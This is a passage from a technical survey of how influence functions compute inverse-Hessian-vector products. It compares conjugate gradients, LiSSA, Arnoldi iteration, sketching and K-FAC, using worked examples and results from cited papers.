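times the initial error, where the size of an error e is √(eᵀAe). With κ = 910, the bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction within 80 steps. The number of steps grows with the square root of κ, whereas plain gradient descent needs a number proportional to κ itself, or about 4,200 steps here. Conjugate gradients often does better than the bound when many eigenvalues lie close together, as the damped eigenvalues near λ usually do.

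Koh and Liang used conjugate gradients as their exact reference for logistic regression on handwritten digits. The predicted effects of removing training images closely matched the results of retraining. For deep networks, researchers stop much earlier. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026), which uses a similar inverse for a different purpose, stops after 20 steps or once the squared residual falls below 1% of the squared length of v. A small residual can still correspond to a larger error in a flat direction. In the three-direction example, that rule would allow a residual of length 0.17. If all of it lay in the flattest direction, the score would be off by 1.57, or 16%.

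### Why minibatch noise harms conjugate gradients

Each product with the full matrix requires a pass over all n training examples. Using a minibatch reduces this work but causes problems for conjugate gradients. If the batch changes between steps, directions that are conjugate under one matrix are no longer conjugate under the next. Noise also enters τ and β through ratios, so it does not average out over the steps. If the batch stays the same, the method converges to the solution for that batch's matrix instead of the solution for G.

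The mini-batch matrix can differ greatly from the full-data matrix in the directions of highest curvature. Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, studied a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They took batches of 512 images, found the 100 directions in which each batch's regularised Gauss-Newton matrix had the highest curvature, and measured the curvature in the same directions on the whole training set. The batch overestimated it about tenfold. Tatzel and colleagues attribute this to regression to the mean, because the directions were chosen for their extreme curvature on one batch and are less extreme on other data. Larger batches reduced the bias but did not remove it.

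If a direction's curvature is well above the damping, overestimating it tenfold makes that direction's contribution to the influence score ten times too small. In other directions, the curvature estimate is too low and the contribution is too large. A Gauss-Newton matrix built from 512 images and 100 classes has at most 512 × 99 = 50,688 nonzero eigenvalues, so every remaining direction has zero estimated curvature and only the damping limits its contribution.

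Tatzel and colleagues also found that although the directions chosen by conjugate gradients slope downwards on the batch, most of them slope upwards on the full training set. This result applies only partly to influence functions, because the starting gradient in their setting comes from the same batch as the curvature, whereas in an influence calculation it comes from the query.

### LiSSA as a truncated series

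Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan designed LiSSA, the Linear time Stochastic Second-order Algorithm, to train generalised linear models such as logistic regression. Koh and Liang took the part that computes an IHVP and applied it to neural networks.

It starts from the geometric series. For any number a between 0 and 2, 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …. The same holds for a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues all lie in that range. Multiplying A by a small enough positive number α, the scale, brings its eigenvalues into the range, and then

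A⁻¹v = α[v + (I − αA)v + (I − αA)²v + …].

There is no need to compute the powers separately. If xⱼ is the sum of the first j terms, then

xⱼ = αv + (I − αA)xⱼ₋₁ = xⱼ₋₁ − α(Axⱼ₋₁ − v).

The bracket on the right is the gradient of q at xⱼ₋₁, so adding one more term of the series is the same as taking one step of gradient descent on q with learning rate α. LiSSA replaces A at each step with an estimate from a fresh random batch, which turns this into stochastic gradient descent. Because each batch is independent of the current x, the expected value of x at every step equals its value in the full-data sequence.

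Koh and Liang used a single training image per step. On the digits model, they got accurate influence estimates by averaging 10 runs of 5,000 steps each. This took 50,000 single-image products, fewer than one pass over the 55,000 training images would take. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images. They found LiSSA significantly faster than conjugate gradients.

The steepest direction limits the scale α. In the three-direction example, α should stay below 1/100.1, or about 0.01. At 0.03, each step would double the error in the steep direction and the series would diverge. The table shows the result for α = 0.009, with the full matrix used at every step to avoid sampling noise.

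| Terms | Steep direction | Middle direction | Flat direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 1.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 5.71 | 6.63 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 9.03 | 9.95 |
| Exact | 0.01 | 0.91 | 9.09 | 10.01 |

The steep direction converges within a few terms, but it requires a scale so small that the flat direction, which contributes most of the influence, needs thousands of terms.

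### Stopping early acts as extra damping

Keeping only the first term of the series, αv, gives a multiple of the plain dot product between the two gradients. Adding terms gradually moves the score from that dot product towards the damped influence score. Wang and colleagues describe the intermediate scores as influence scores with too much damping.

Take a direction in which A has the eigenvalue a = σ + λ. The first J terms of the series multiply v in that direction by

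[1 − (1 − αa)ᴶ] / a ≈ (1 − e^(−αJa)) / a.

If a is much larger than 1/(αJ), the exponential is close to zero and the factor is about 1/a, the correct value. If a is much smaller, the factor is about αJ, no matter how flat the direction is. The simpler expression 1/(a + 1/(αJ)) approaches the same values in both cases. Stopping after J terms therefore resembles computing the exact inverse with damping of λ + 1/(αJ) instead of λ.

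In the example, 1,000 terms with α = 0.009 add an implicit damping of 0.11 to the chosen 0.1, for a total of 0.21. The exact inverse with that total damping gives 5.36, while the truncated series gives 6.63. The rule describes the effect of truncation well but overstates its size. For large J, the true factor can exceed the approximate one by up to about 30%.

Truncation can also change which training examples rank highest. Suppose one example has gradient (0,3,0), another has (0,0,1), and the query gradient is still (1,1,1). Their exact scores have magnitudes 2.73 and 9.09. After 100 terms the magnitudes are 1.72 and 0.86, so the order is reversed.

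Users can easily overlook the extra damping because they never set it directly. Wang and colleagues tried learning rates in powers of ten for a plain version of LiSSA and found that the best value ranged from 1 on handwritten digits to 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The LDS was very sensitive to the learning rate. At the CIFAR-10 rate, stopping after 200 steps would add an implicit damping of 0.5, about 36 times the damping of 0.014 they had chosen.

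### Faster runs with batches of one

*FASTIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) aimed to make LiSSA fast enough for routine use on language classifiers. The main test used a version of the 2018 language model BERT with 14.7 million trainable parameters and about 390,000 training examples. Guo and colleagues cut the time needed to find the most influential examples for one query from more than two hours to about a minute and a half, an 82-fold speedup.

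Scoring only the 1,000 training examples nearest to the query in the model's internal representation accounted for a factor of about ten of that speedup. Faster LiSSA settings contributed another factor of 3.5. These were batches of a single example, 1,000 to 2,000 steps, and an average over one to four independent runs. Running on four GPUs contributed roughly a factor of two.

The fast scores had a rank correlation above 0.99 with the slow ones. But the slow scores also came from LiSSA, so the comparison would not reveal any error common to both. Even when the filtering kept the nearest 5,000 examples, they included only about 20% of the most influential ones.

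### When LiSSA converges

Klochkov and Liu set out to replace trial and error with rules for LiSSA's three settings: the scale, the batch size and the number of steps. Let x* be the exact IHVP, xₜ the estimate after t steps, and σₘₐₓ the largest eigenvalue of G. Their theorem has two parts. If α < 1/(σₘₐₓ + λ), the average over runs converges:

‖E[xₜ] − x*‖ ≤ (1 − αλ)ᵗ ‖x₀ − x*‖.

This does not guarantee that any single run converges. For that, Klochkov and Liu require a number δ between 0 and 1 such that, in every direction,

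(I − αA)² + α²(E[G̃²] − G²) ≤ (1 − δ)I,

where G̃ is the matrix computed from one random batch. The left side is the factor by which a step multiplies the expected squared error. Its second term comes entirely from the difference between batches. If the condition holds, then

E‖xₜ − x*‖² ≤ (1 − δ)ᵗ(2‖x₀ − x*‖² + ‖x*‖²) + (α²/δ)·E‖(G̃ − G)x*‖².

The first part of this bound shrinks with every step. The second is sampling noise, which more steps cannot remove.

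The average can converge while individual runs diverge. Suppose, for example, that 100 directions all have an average curvature of 1, but each training example has curvature 100 in one direction and zero in the others. With damping of 0.1, a scale of 1/1.1 and one example per batch, each step multiplies the existing error in a given direction by 0.91 with probability 0.99 and by −90 with probability 0.01. These multipliers average to zero, but the expected squared error grows 82-fold at every step. With batches of 200 examples, each step cuts the existing squared error by more than half on average.

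To turn the condition into a usable rule, Klochkov and Liu assume that

E[G̃²] − G² ≤ (C/|B|)·tr(G)·G,

where |B| is the batch size, tr(G) is the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues), and C is a constant they set to 2. They derive this for independently sampled examples under an assumption about the distribution of gradients. For language models, they also assume that the gradients of different tokens in a sequence are mostly unrelated. Measurements on two image classifiers and one language model supported the predicted scaling with batch size. The rule that follows is

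α = 1/(σₘₐₓ + λ), |B| ≥ C·tr(G)/σₘₐₓ, and a number of steps proportional to 1/(αλ).

The simplified error bound omits the factor 1/δ from the sampling term. With the settings recommended for Mistral, δ is about 0.002, so the noise could be up to 500 times larger than the simplified bound implies. The omission doesn't affect the conditions for convergence.

### Recommended settings and the role of damping

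The rule requires only the trace and largest eigenvalue of G, and products with G are enough to estimate both. Klochkov and Liu estimated the trace by averaging gᵀG̃g over 1,600 random vectors g, and the largest eigenvalue by compressing G with random projections. They used ImageNet photographs for the two ResNet image classifiers and web text for the three language models. In the table, the trace is their average eigenvalue multiplied by the number of parameters, and the settings assume λ = 5.

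| Model | Parameters | Trace of G | Largest eigenvalue | Maximum scale | Minimum batch | Minimum steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 14,500 | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 20,400 | 470 | 0.002 | 5 images | 200 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 12,100 | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama 1 | 7 billion | 39,800 | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
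| Mistral | 7 billion | 573,000 | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

The batch size for ResNet-50 appears to be a mistake, since the rule gives about 87 images. For the language models, the minimum batch size is smaller than a typical training sequence, so one sequence per step is enough to prevent divergence. Larger batches would still reduce the noise.

The step counts are low mainly because the damping is high. Klochkov and Liu chose λ = 5 for demonstration and used 2/(αλ) steps. At λ = 0.05, the same rule gives about 200,000 steps on Mistral. For a single query, that takes as much computation as the gradients of about 330,000 sequences. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used damping between 0.0009 and 0.1 on their smaller models. Even at λ = 5, stopping after 2/(αλ) steps adds an implicit damping of 2.5.

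Damping this strong also removes most of the inverse's effect. The eigenvalues of G sum to its trace, so at most tr(G)/5 of them can exceed 5. For OPT, this bound is about 2,400 out of 1.3 billion. In most of the other directions, the damped inverse divides the gradient by roughly 5, so the score is close to a gradient dot product that gives less weight to a few thousand high-curvature directions.

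Klochkov and Liu compared ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, using OPT with λ = 5. For unrelated sentences, plain gradient similarity was generally higher than influence similarity. Influence similarity was consistently higher between a sentence and its paraphrase than between unrelated sentences. They suggest that steep directions carry general features of language, such as sentence structure, while flatter ones carry specific content. The test is small, and the scale they report, 0.003, would make the LiSSA series diverge if their eigenvalue estimate for OPT is right.

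### Checking LiSSA against the PBRF

Klochkov and Liu also compared LiSSA with the PBRF on both ResNets. For each of 25 random training images, they computed influence scores on 500 test images, then fine-tuned the model on the PBRF objective and measured the actual changes. The scores closely matched the measured changes for some training images. For others, both were too close to zero to compare, or both were large but disagreed. Klochkov and Liu suggest that the large values disagreed because fine-tuning moved the model too far for a quadratic approximation to hold. They give no overall correlation, so the comparison shows only that LiSSA can match the PBRF for some images.

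The comparison also cannot show whether LiSSA ran long enough, because Klochkov and Liu fine-tuned with the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps as LiSSA. For small changes, fine-tuning on the PBRF objective follows the same recursion as LiSSA, so stopping too early would shrink both results in the same way.

Their test of batch size is more informative. They ran LiSSA on ResNet-18 for 1,000 steps with batches of 200, 100 and 10 images. For batches of 10, they averaged ten runs to use as much data as with batches of 100, but the scores still settled more slowly. This counts against the FASTIF recipe of using tiny batches and reducing the noise with repeated runs, at least for this network.

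Choosing the examples used to estimate the Hessian more carefully may help a little. Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, attribute LiSSA's unreliable estimates to random sampling. They tried to make an image classifier forget one of its ten classes, and sampled examples according to the model's predicted class probabilities. With this method, 900 examples matched the best result that random sampling reached with 1,300. The advantage shrank as the sample size grew.

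### Products on models with up to 120 billion parameters

For the largest models, even one product is difficult to compute because the parameters do not fit on a single GPU. Training software splits them across many GPUs, and a standard Hessian-vector product would force each GPU to gather all of them. Granziol and Juarev avoid this with the finite-difference formula. Each GPU shifts its own share of the parameters by εv, the software computes the gradient as usual, and both steps are repeated with the shift reversed.

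| Model | GPUs | Sequences per batch | Seconds per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 1 | 160 | 12.40 |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 8 | 160 | 2.16 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 8 | 64 | 9.36 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 16 | 72 | 5.20 |

The sequences were 1,024 tokens long, and peak memory was between 63 and 69 gigabytes. At 9.36 seconds per product, 1,000 steps of conjugate gradients on the 32-billion-parameter model would take 2.6 hours for one query. The solver must also store several vectors with one entry per parameter, each taking 128 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. EK-FAC avoids this repeated work for each query by using a curvature matrix that is easy to invert.

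Granziol and Juarev present their method as a basis for exact influence calculations, but their experiments measure the Hessian's eigenvalues instead. The largest model they studied was OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, for which they used ten Hessian-vector products and sequences of 64 tokens. They found very large negative eigenvalues. Conjugate gradients and LiSSA would both need enormous damping to work on such a Hessian, so an influence calculation at this scale would need the same technique for products with G.

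They also used their Hessian-vector products to test whether a model's layers can be treated separately, as K-FAC does. For a random vector v, they compared each layer's part of Hv with the result from that layer's block of H alone. On the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average relative error was 0.94 and the cosine similarity was 0.31. On a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, the error was 1.21 and the similarity was close to zero. Discarding the interactions between layers greatly changes the product for random vectors. The effect on influence scores may be smaller, because some of those interactions come from the residual R, which G already leaves out.

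## Keeping only the leading eigenvectors with Arnoldi iteration

Conjugate gradients and LiSSA repeat the whole computation for every query, whereas eigenvectors of the curvature matrix can be reused. The inverse divides a vector's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so once we have the eigenvectors, an IHVP takes only dot products and divisions. A modern network has far too many eigenvectors to compute them all, but Arnoldi iteration can find the ones with the largest eigenvalues using only Hessian-vector products.

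*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa et al., 2021) applied this method to transformers with up to 300 million parameters. The leading eigenvectors were computed once and stored, and every other direction was ignored. This is risky because the ignored directions can contribute most of the score. In the three-direction example from the first section, the flattest direction contributes 9.09 of a total score of 10.01.

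### Building the subspace

Multiplying a vector by H scales its component along each eigenvector by the eigenvalue, so repeated multiplication turns the vector towards the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. In the example, (1,1,1) becomes (100, 1, 0.01) and then (10,000, 1, 0.0001). The Krylov subspace of order n contains all linear combinations of v, Hv, H²v, …, Hⁿv. Even when n is far smaller than the number of parameters, this subspace usually contains good approximations to the leading eigenvectors.

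These vectors make a poor basis because they soon point in almost the same direction. Arnoldi iteration, which dates from 1951, builds a basis of perpendicular unit vectors instead. It starts from a random unit vector w₀, and each step does the following:

1. It multiplies the newest basis vector by H, which takes one HVP.
2. It takes the dot product of the result with every basis vector so far and records these numbers in a small matrix T.
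3. It subtracts the components along those basis vectors, which leaves only the new direction.
4. It records the length of the remainder in T, rescales the remainder to length 1 and adds it to the basis.

After n steps, T is an n × n matrix with entries wᵢᵀHwⱼ, which describe how H acts within the subspace. Schioppa and colleagues use n = 200, so finding the eigenvectors of T is trivial. The entries of each eigenvector are weights on the basis vectors wᵢ, and the weighted sum approximates an eigenvector of H with the same eigenvalue.

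In the example, starting from (1,1,1)/√3, two steps produce a 2 × 2 matrix with eigenvalues 99.995 and 0.50. The first is within 0.005% of the largest true eigenvalue, 100, while the second falls between the other two, 1 and 0.01. Because the largest eigenvalues converge first, Schioppa and colleagues run 200 steps but keep only the k eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, with k between 10 and 100 in most experiments.

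For a symmetric matrix such as H, most of the subtractions in step 3 are unnecessary in exact arithmetic. The product Hwᵢ is a combination of w₀, …, wᵢ₊₁, so it is perpendicular to every later basis vector. By symmetry, Hwⱼ then has no component along any basis vector before wⱼ₋₁. Each step therefore subtracts only two components, and T is zero except on its diagonal and the entries next to it. This shorter procedure is called Lanczos iteration, and *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) treats the names Arnoldi and Lanczos as interchangeable for the Hessian.

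Rounding errors gradually make the basis vectors less perpendicular, so programs usually still subtract the components along all earlier basis vectors, which requires storing the whole basis. Using a different minibatch for each HVP also makes T slightly asymmetric. deel-ai's *Arnoldi Influence Calculator* has an option to make T symmetric before computing its eigenvalues.

### Projecting the gradients

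Let u₁, …, uₖ be the eigenvectors kept and σ₁, …, σₖ their eigenvalues. The query gradient reduces to k numbers qⱼ = uⱼ·∇f, and each training gradient to k numbers gⱼ = uⱼ·∇L. The score is then

−Σⱼ qⱼgⱼ/σⱼ, summed over the k eigenvectors.

The number gⱼ is the rate at which the loss changes as the parameters move along uⱼ. Forward-mode differentiation computes this rate during the forward pass by tracking how fast each intermediate value changes along uⱼ, so it doesn't need to build the full gradient. With k = 10, the projections of 100 million training examples fit in 4 gigabytes.

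A random projection also reduces each gradient to a few numbers, but it does not preserve the action of H. H only rescales an eigenvector, so it maps a subspace spanned by eigenvectors to itself. Inverting H within such a subspace therefore gives the same result as inverting all of H and then restricting to the subspace. Other subspaces lack this property. In the example, both gradients lie on the line through (1,1,1), but the average damped curvature along that line is 33.77, so inverting within it gives a score of magnitude 3/33.77 = 0.09 instead of 10.01.

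Schioppa and colleagues compared the two kinds of subspace on a handwritten-digit classifier with about 3,000 parameters, few enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. Random projection needed considerably more dimensions than Arnoldi iteration to recover the largest eigenvalues.

### Finding mislabelled data

Schioppa and colleagues' main test used self-influence, the magnitude of an example's influence on its own loss. A model has to memorise mislabelled examples, so they should have high self-influence. They gave random labels to 20% of the training digits, trained a network, and checked whether those examples ranked highest by self-influence. They measured average precision, which is 100 if every mislabelled example ranks above every correctly labelled one.

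On the small network, keeping more eigenvectors improved the ranking until it beat the one from the exact Hessian. The paper suggests that near-zero eigenvalues made the exact inverse unreliable. Because an approximation beat the exact Hessian, success on this test is not evidence of an accurate IHVP.

One experiment, on a network with 800,000 parameters, compared Arnoldi iteration with LiSSA and two methods that ignore curvature. The first, TracIn (2020), averages gradient dot products over checkpoints saved during training. The second compresses gradients by random projection and takes their dot products.

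| Method | Scoring time in seconds | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 steps | 4,900 | 95.0 |
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | 42 | 98.7 |
| TracIn, final checkpoint only | 5 | 94.0 |
| Random projection, 100 dimensions | 1.9 | 93.9 |
| Arnoldi, 100 eigenvectors | 1.9 | 92.9 |
| Arnoldi, 10 eigenvectors | 0.2 | 84.0 |

Arnoldi iteration gave slightly worse rankings than random projection. Computing the Hessian-vector products on the full dataset instead of batches of 512 hardly changed the results, so minibatch noise was not the reason.

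Schioppa and colleagues claim that Arnoldi iteration is three to four orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA and about ten times faster than TracIn. But the scoring times leave out the 353 seconds it took to find the eigenvectors. With that time included, Arnoldi is about 14 times faster than LiSSA in this test and slower than TracIn. This setup happens only once, so it matters less for larger datasets. LiSSA is also especially slow at computing self-influence, because it has to solve a new system for every training example.

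### Runs on large transformers

The best results came from machine translation. Schioppa and colleagues trained a German–English transformer on 6 million sentence pairs, then scrambled the translations in 256 of 4,096 sampled pairs. With 20 eigenvectors, Arnoldi iteration found the scrambled pairs with an average precision of 54.4, compared with 28.0 for a random projection of the same size. Using only the last three decoder layers reduced Arnoldi's score to 28.5.

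They then used 10 eigenvectors to score a noisy web corpus of 100 million sentence pairs. At the reported speed of 2.2 million pairs per hour on a 16-core TPU, this would take about 45 hours. Training on the whole corpus gave a BLEU score of 17.8 (BLEU measures overlap with human translations). Training on only the 10% of pairs with the lowest self-influence gave 30.8. Selecting the same amount by random projection gave 28.6, so curvature information clearly helped to select better data here.

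The largest model Schioppa and colleagues used was an image classifier with 300 million parameters, in experiments on about 14 million ImageNet images. Finding 200 eigenvalues took 15 hours on a four-core TPU. At four bytes per number, the 200 basis vectors take up 240 gigabytes, and the researchers had to move them out of the TPU's memory.

To test the scores, they fine-tuned this classifier on CIFAR-10 and searched for mislabelled images. They report that Arnoldi iteration performed best, but its average precision was higher than random projection's in only two of six comparisons. With the full model and 20 eigenvectors, its average precision was 57.4, compared with 59.2 for random projection. They acknowledge that accounting for curvature may be unnecessary for this task.

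Park and colleagues later tested Arnoldi-based influence with the LDS. They found it much faster than the original method but not very predictive.

### Two lemmas about small eigenvalues

Schioppa and colleagues justify dropping the small eigenvalues with two lemmas. As in the previous section, the IHVP is the x that minimises q(x) = ½xᵀHx − vᵀx, where v is now the training example's gradient. Let qₖ be the same function with only the k leading eigenvalues of H. The first lemma bounds the difference:

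0 ≤ q(x) − qₖ(x) ≤ ½|σₖ₊₁|·‖x‖².

It also shows that an error of size ε along eigenvector k+1 raises q above its minimum by ½ε²σₖ₊₁. Errors in flat directions therefore seem to matter less.

The lower bound holds only if the discarded eigenvalues are non-negative, which is always true for G but not for H. A more serious problem is that the lemma compares the two functions at the same x, while influence depends on where the minimum lies. If the gradient has component g in a direction with eigenvalue σ, the minimum lies at g/σ along it. Discarding that direction sets the estimate's component there to zero, so ε = g/σ and q rises by g²/(2σ). For a given g, the rise is larger in flatter directions. In the damped example, discarding the flattest direction loses 4.5 of the possible 5.0 decrease in q.

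The second lemma concerns noise. Suppose the program inverts H + E instead of H, where E is a random error with mean zero, and let y be the true IHVP. The variance of the estimated IHVP along eigenvector uⱼ is then approximately

Var(uⱼᵀEy)/σⱼ².

An error of a given size therefore does far more damage in a flat direction than in a steep one. The lemma assumes that v is exact, that E is small enough to ignore second-order effects, and that E does not favour any eigenvector. Minibatches violate the last condition because they greatly overestimate curvature in the directions that look steepest on the batch, as Tatzel and colleagues found.

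Noise is a good reason to distrust flat directions, but damping also limits its effect. It changes the divisor to (σⱼ + λ)², which is at least λ² if σⱼ is non-negative. In the flattest direction of the example, this reduces the variance amplification from 10,000 to 83.

### Discarding or damping the remaining directions

Instead of discarding the remaining directions, we can treat their curvature as zero and keep the damping. The inverse then multiplies every component outside the leading eigenvectors by 1/λ. A matrix formula called the Woodbury identity gives this inverse directly:

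(1/λ)I − Σⱼ [σⱼ / (λ(σⱼ + λ))] uⱼuⱼᵀ, summed over the k eigenvectors.

The first term divides the whole gradient by λ, and the sum corrects this along the leading eigenvectors. The table shows the magnitude of the score for both designs in the three-direction example, with λ = 0.1.

| Eigenvectors kept | Remaining directions discarded | Remaining directions damped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.00 |
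| 1 | 0.01 | 20.01 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 10.92 |
| 3 | 10.01 | 10.01 |

Keeping two eigenvectors and discarding the rest loses 91% of the score, while damping overstates it by 9%. Damping overestimates the contribution of a missing direction with eigenvalue σ by a factor of 1 + σ/λ. The factor is 1.1 for the eigenvalue of 0.01 but 11 for the eigenvalue of 1, so damping works well only after the method has found every eigenvalue comparable to λ or larger. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the largest eigenvalues of H correspond to the smallest eigenvalues of its inverse, so discarding the rest keeps the terms with the least weight.

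Schioppa and colleagues also ran Arnoldi iteration on the inverse Hessian to find the flattest directions instead. With 10 vectors, this raised average precision on the digits from 84.0 to 91.9, but with 100 it gave no improvement. Each Arnoldi step needed its own run of LiSSA. They used 50 LiSSA steps, which may be too few to resolve very flat directions.

The main advantage of discarding the other eigenvectors is that it requires storing only k numbers per example. Keeping the term (1/λ)I would require the dot product of the full gradients, or of compressed versions that preserve it.

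Most Arnoldi-based influence methods discard all but the leading eigenvectors. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sets the remaining eigenvalues of the approximate inverse to zero, and *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) uses the same truncated inverse. The software described in dattri's *Hessian, HVP, and IHVP* can add damping to each HVP, but by default it keeps only 100 eigenvectors.

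In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) defend discarding the other eigenvectors on the grounds that the result describes how the model would change if its parameters could move only along the leading ones. They derive this for directions with exactly zero curvature, where H has no inverse. For G, holding those directions fixed loses nothing, because no training gradient has a component there. But keeping only 10 or 100 eigenvectors also holds fixed many directions with small, nonzero curvature. Wang and colleagues later found that resolving low-curvature directions improves the LDS.

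The damped design first appeared in work on hypergradients, which are derivatives of a training outcome with respect to settings such as the strength of regularisation. *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (Hataya and Yamada, 2023) approximates H from a small set of its columns, adds a small multiple of the identity matrix and inverts the result with the Woodbury identity. *Bi-Level Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (2025) uses the same method in reinforcement learning.

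*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses the damped design for influence functions. It first compresses the gradients by random projection, then finds the leading directions from a singular value decomposition of the compressed training gradients. On GPT-2, plain dot products of the compressed gradients had an LDS of 0.06, and a full damped inverse for each layer raised this to 0.31. A full inverse did not fit in memory with a larger projection, but keeping 4,096 directions per layer gave an LDS of 0.35, and keeping 16,384 gave 0.39.

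Li and colleagues explain that so few directions are enough because the correction for a direction is small when its curvature is well below the damping, and the training gradients also have little energy in such directions. It helps that they base the damping on the average of the leading eigenvalues, which is higher than the overall average. Their public code also has an option to estimate the curvature of the missing directions instead of setting it to zero.

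### Sketching the basis vectors

Both designs improve with more eigenvectors, but storing them takes a lot of memory. For the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model in the previous section, up to about 2,400 eigenvalues could exceed a damping of 5. Storing that many eigenvectors would take about 12 terabytes.

Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, reduces the memory by sketching, which compresses each vector with a random linear map Φ that nearly preserves lengths. Arnoldi iteration then uses the product ΦHΦᵀv instead of Hv, so each basis vector has only D entries, one for each dimension of the sketch. A dense random matrix for Φ would be too large to store. Schioppa's most accurate new sketch instead applies a series of cheap operations:

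1. It flips the signs of randomly chosen entries.
2. It mixes all the entries with a Hadamard transform, a fast operation that uses only additions and subtractions.
3. It multiplies each entry by a random Gaussian number.
4. It mixes the entries again and keeps the first D, after rescaling.

Storing 1,000 full basis vectors for a version of GPT-2 with 770 million parameters would take 3 terabytes. With D at about one million, they take 4 gigabytes.

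On a smaller GPT-2, sketches with 1,024 entries estimated the ten largest eigenvalues with an average error below 5%. Computing eigenvalues from a single layer, a common shortcut, gave errors of at least 19%. The sketched subspace is random, so the estimates may be less accurate for small eigenvalues. Schioppa tested attribution only with plain gradient dot products, not with an inverse built from sketched eigenvectors.

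The sketches also made it possible to track the Hessian while fine-tuning three language models. In RoBERTa, the largest negative eigenvalue remained substantial relative to the largest positive one. Selecting eigenvalues by absolute value can therefore include negative ones, which reverse the sign of their contributions to the influence score. Schioppa and colleagues had avoided this problem in the 300-million-parameter image classifier by keeping only positive eigenvalues. Applying Arnoldi iteration to G instead of H would also avoid it.

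## Factoring each layer's curvature with K-FAC

Arnoldi iteration finds a few directions of the curvature matrix and discards or simplifies the rest. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps every direction but approximates each layer's curvature with two small matrices. Inverting these matrices takes little computation, and the inverses can be reused for every query.

K-FAC began as a way to train networks. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) used it to choose parameter updates for fully connected networks. *A Kronecker-Factored Approximate Fisher Matrix for Convolution Layers* (Grosse and Martens, 2016) extended it to convolutional networks, and *Kronecker-factored Curvature Approximations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Martens, Ba and Johnson, 2018) extended it to recurrent ones. For influence functions, Grosse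 and colleagues kept only the optimizer's curvature approximation and corrected its eigenvalues.

### The Kronecker product

The Kronecker product A ⊗ S replaces each entry of A with a copy of S multiplied by that entry. Suppose A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and S has rows (1, 0) and (0, 4). Then A ⊗ S is a 4 × 4 matrix with rows (2, 0, 1, 0), (0, 8, 0, 4), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 4). Its top left quarter is 2S, and the other three quarters are S.

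K-FAC relies on two properties of this product:

- The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹.
- Multiplying A ⊗ S by a vector v gives the same numbers as SVAᵀ, where V is a matrix whose columns, stacked on top of each other, form v.

For symmetric A, the inverse times v is therefore S⁻¹VA⁻¹, which can be computed without storing the large matrix. In the example, take v = (1, 1, 1, 1). A⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and S⁻¹ has 1 and ¼ on its diagonal. S⁻¹VA⁻¹ then has rows (0, 1) and (0, ¼), whose columns stack into (0, 0, 1, ¼). Inverting the 4 × 4 matrix gives the same answer.

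### The gradient of one layer

A fully connected layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W. The vector a contains the previous layer's activations, plus a constant 1 if the layer has a bias. Let s be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output Wa. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects only output i, and the derivative of that output with respect to Wᵢⱼ is aⱼ, so the derivative of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ is sᵢaⱼ. The gradient for the whole layer is therefore the outer product saᵀ. For example, if a = (1, 2) and s = (3, −1), the gradient has rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2).

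Stacking the columns turns saᵀ into the vector a ⊗ s. The Fisher matrix averages outer products of such gradients, with labels sampled from the model, so the part of G that belongs to this layer is

E[(a ⊗ s)(a ⊗ s)ᵀ] = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ].

This is still exact, but it is an average of many different Kronecker products, and the inverse rule works only for a single one. In a transformer, the layer's gradient is also a sum of outer products over tokens, which requires a further adjustment.

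### Two assumptions

K-FAC reduces G to one Kronecker product per layer by making two assumptions:

- Layers do not interact. K-FAC sets every entry of G that links weights in different layers to zero. The result is block-diagonal, with one block per layer, and a program can invert each block separately.
- Activations are independent of output gradients. Within a layer, K-FAC replaces the average of the Kronecker products with the Kronecker product of the averages, so that E[aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ] ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[ssᵀ].

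Here A describes the inputs of one layer; it is not the damped matrix G + λI. The approximation requires only that products of two activations be uncorrelated with products of two output gradients.

An ordinary forward pass gives *a*, and a backward pass from a sampled label gives *s*. Martens and Grosse found that one sampled label per input was enough for a good estimate.

### Inverting the factors

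For a query gradient V in a layer, the undamped IHVP is S⁻¹VA⁻¹. If the layer has m inputs and k outputs, the factors contain m² + k² numbers instead of the full curvature matrix's m²k², and inverting them takes on the order of m³ + k³ operations instead of m³k³. The table compares the factors with the full matrix for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs.

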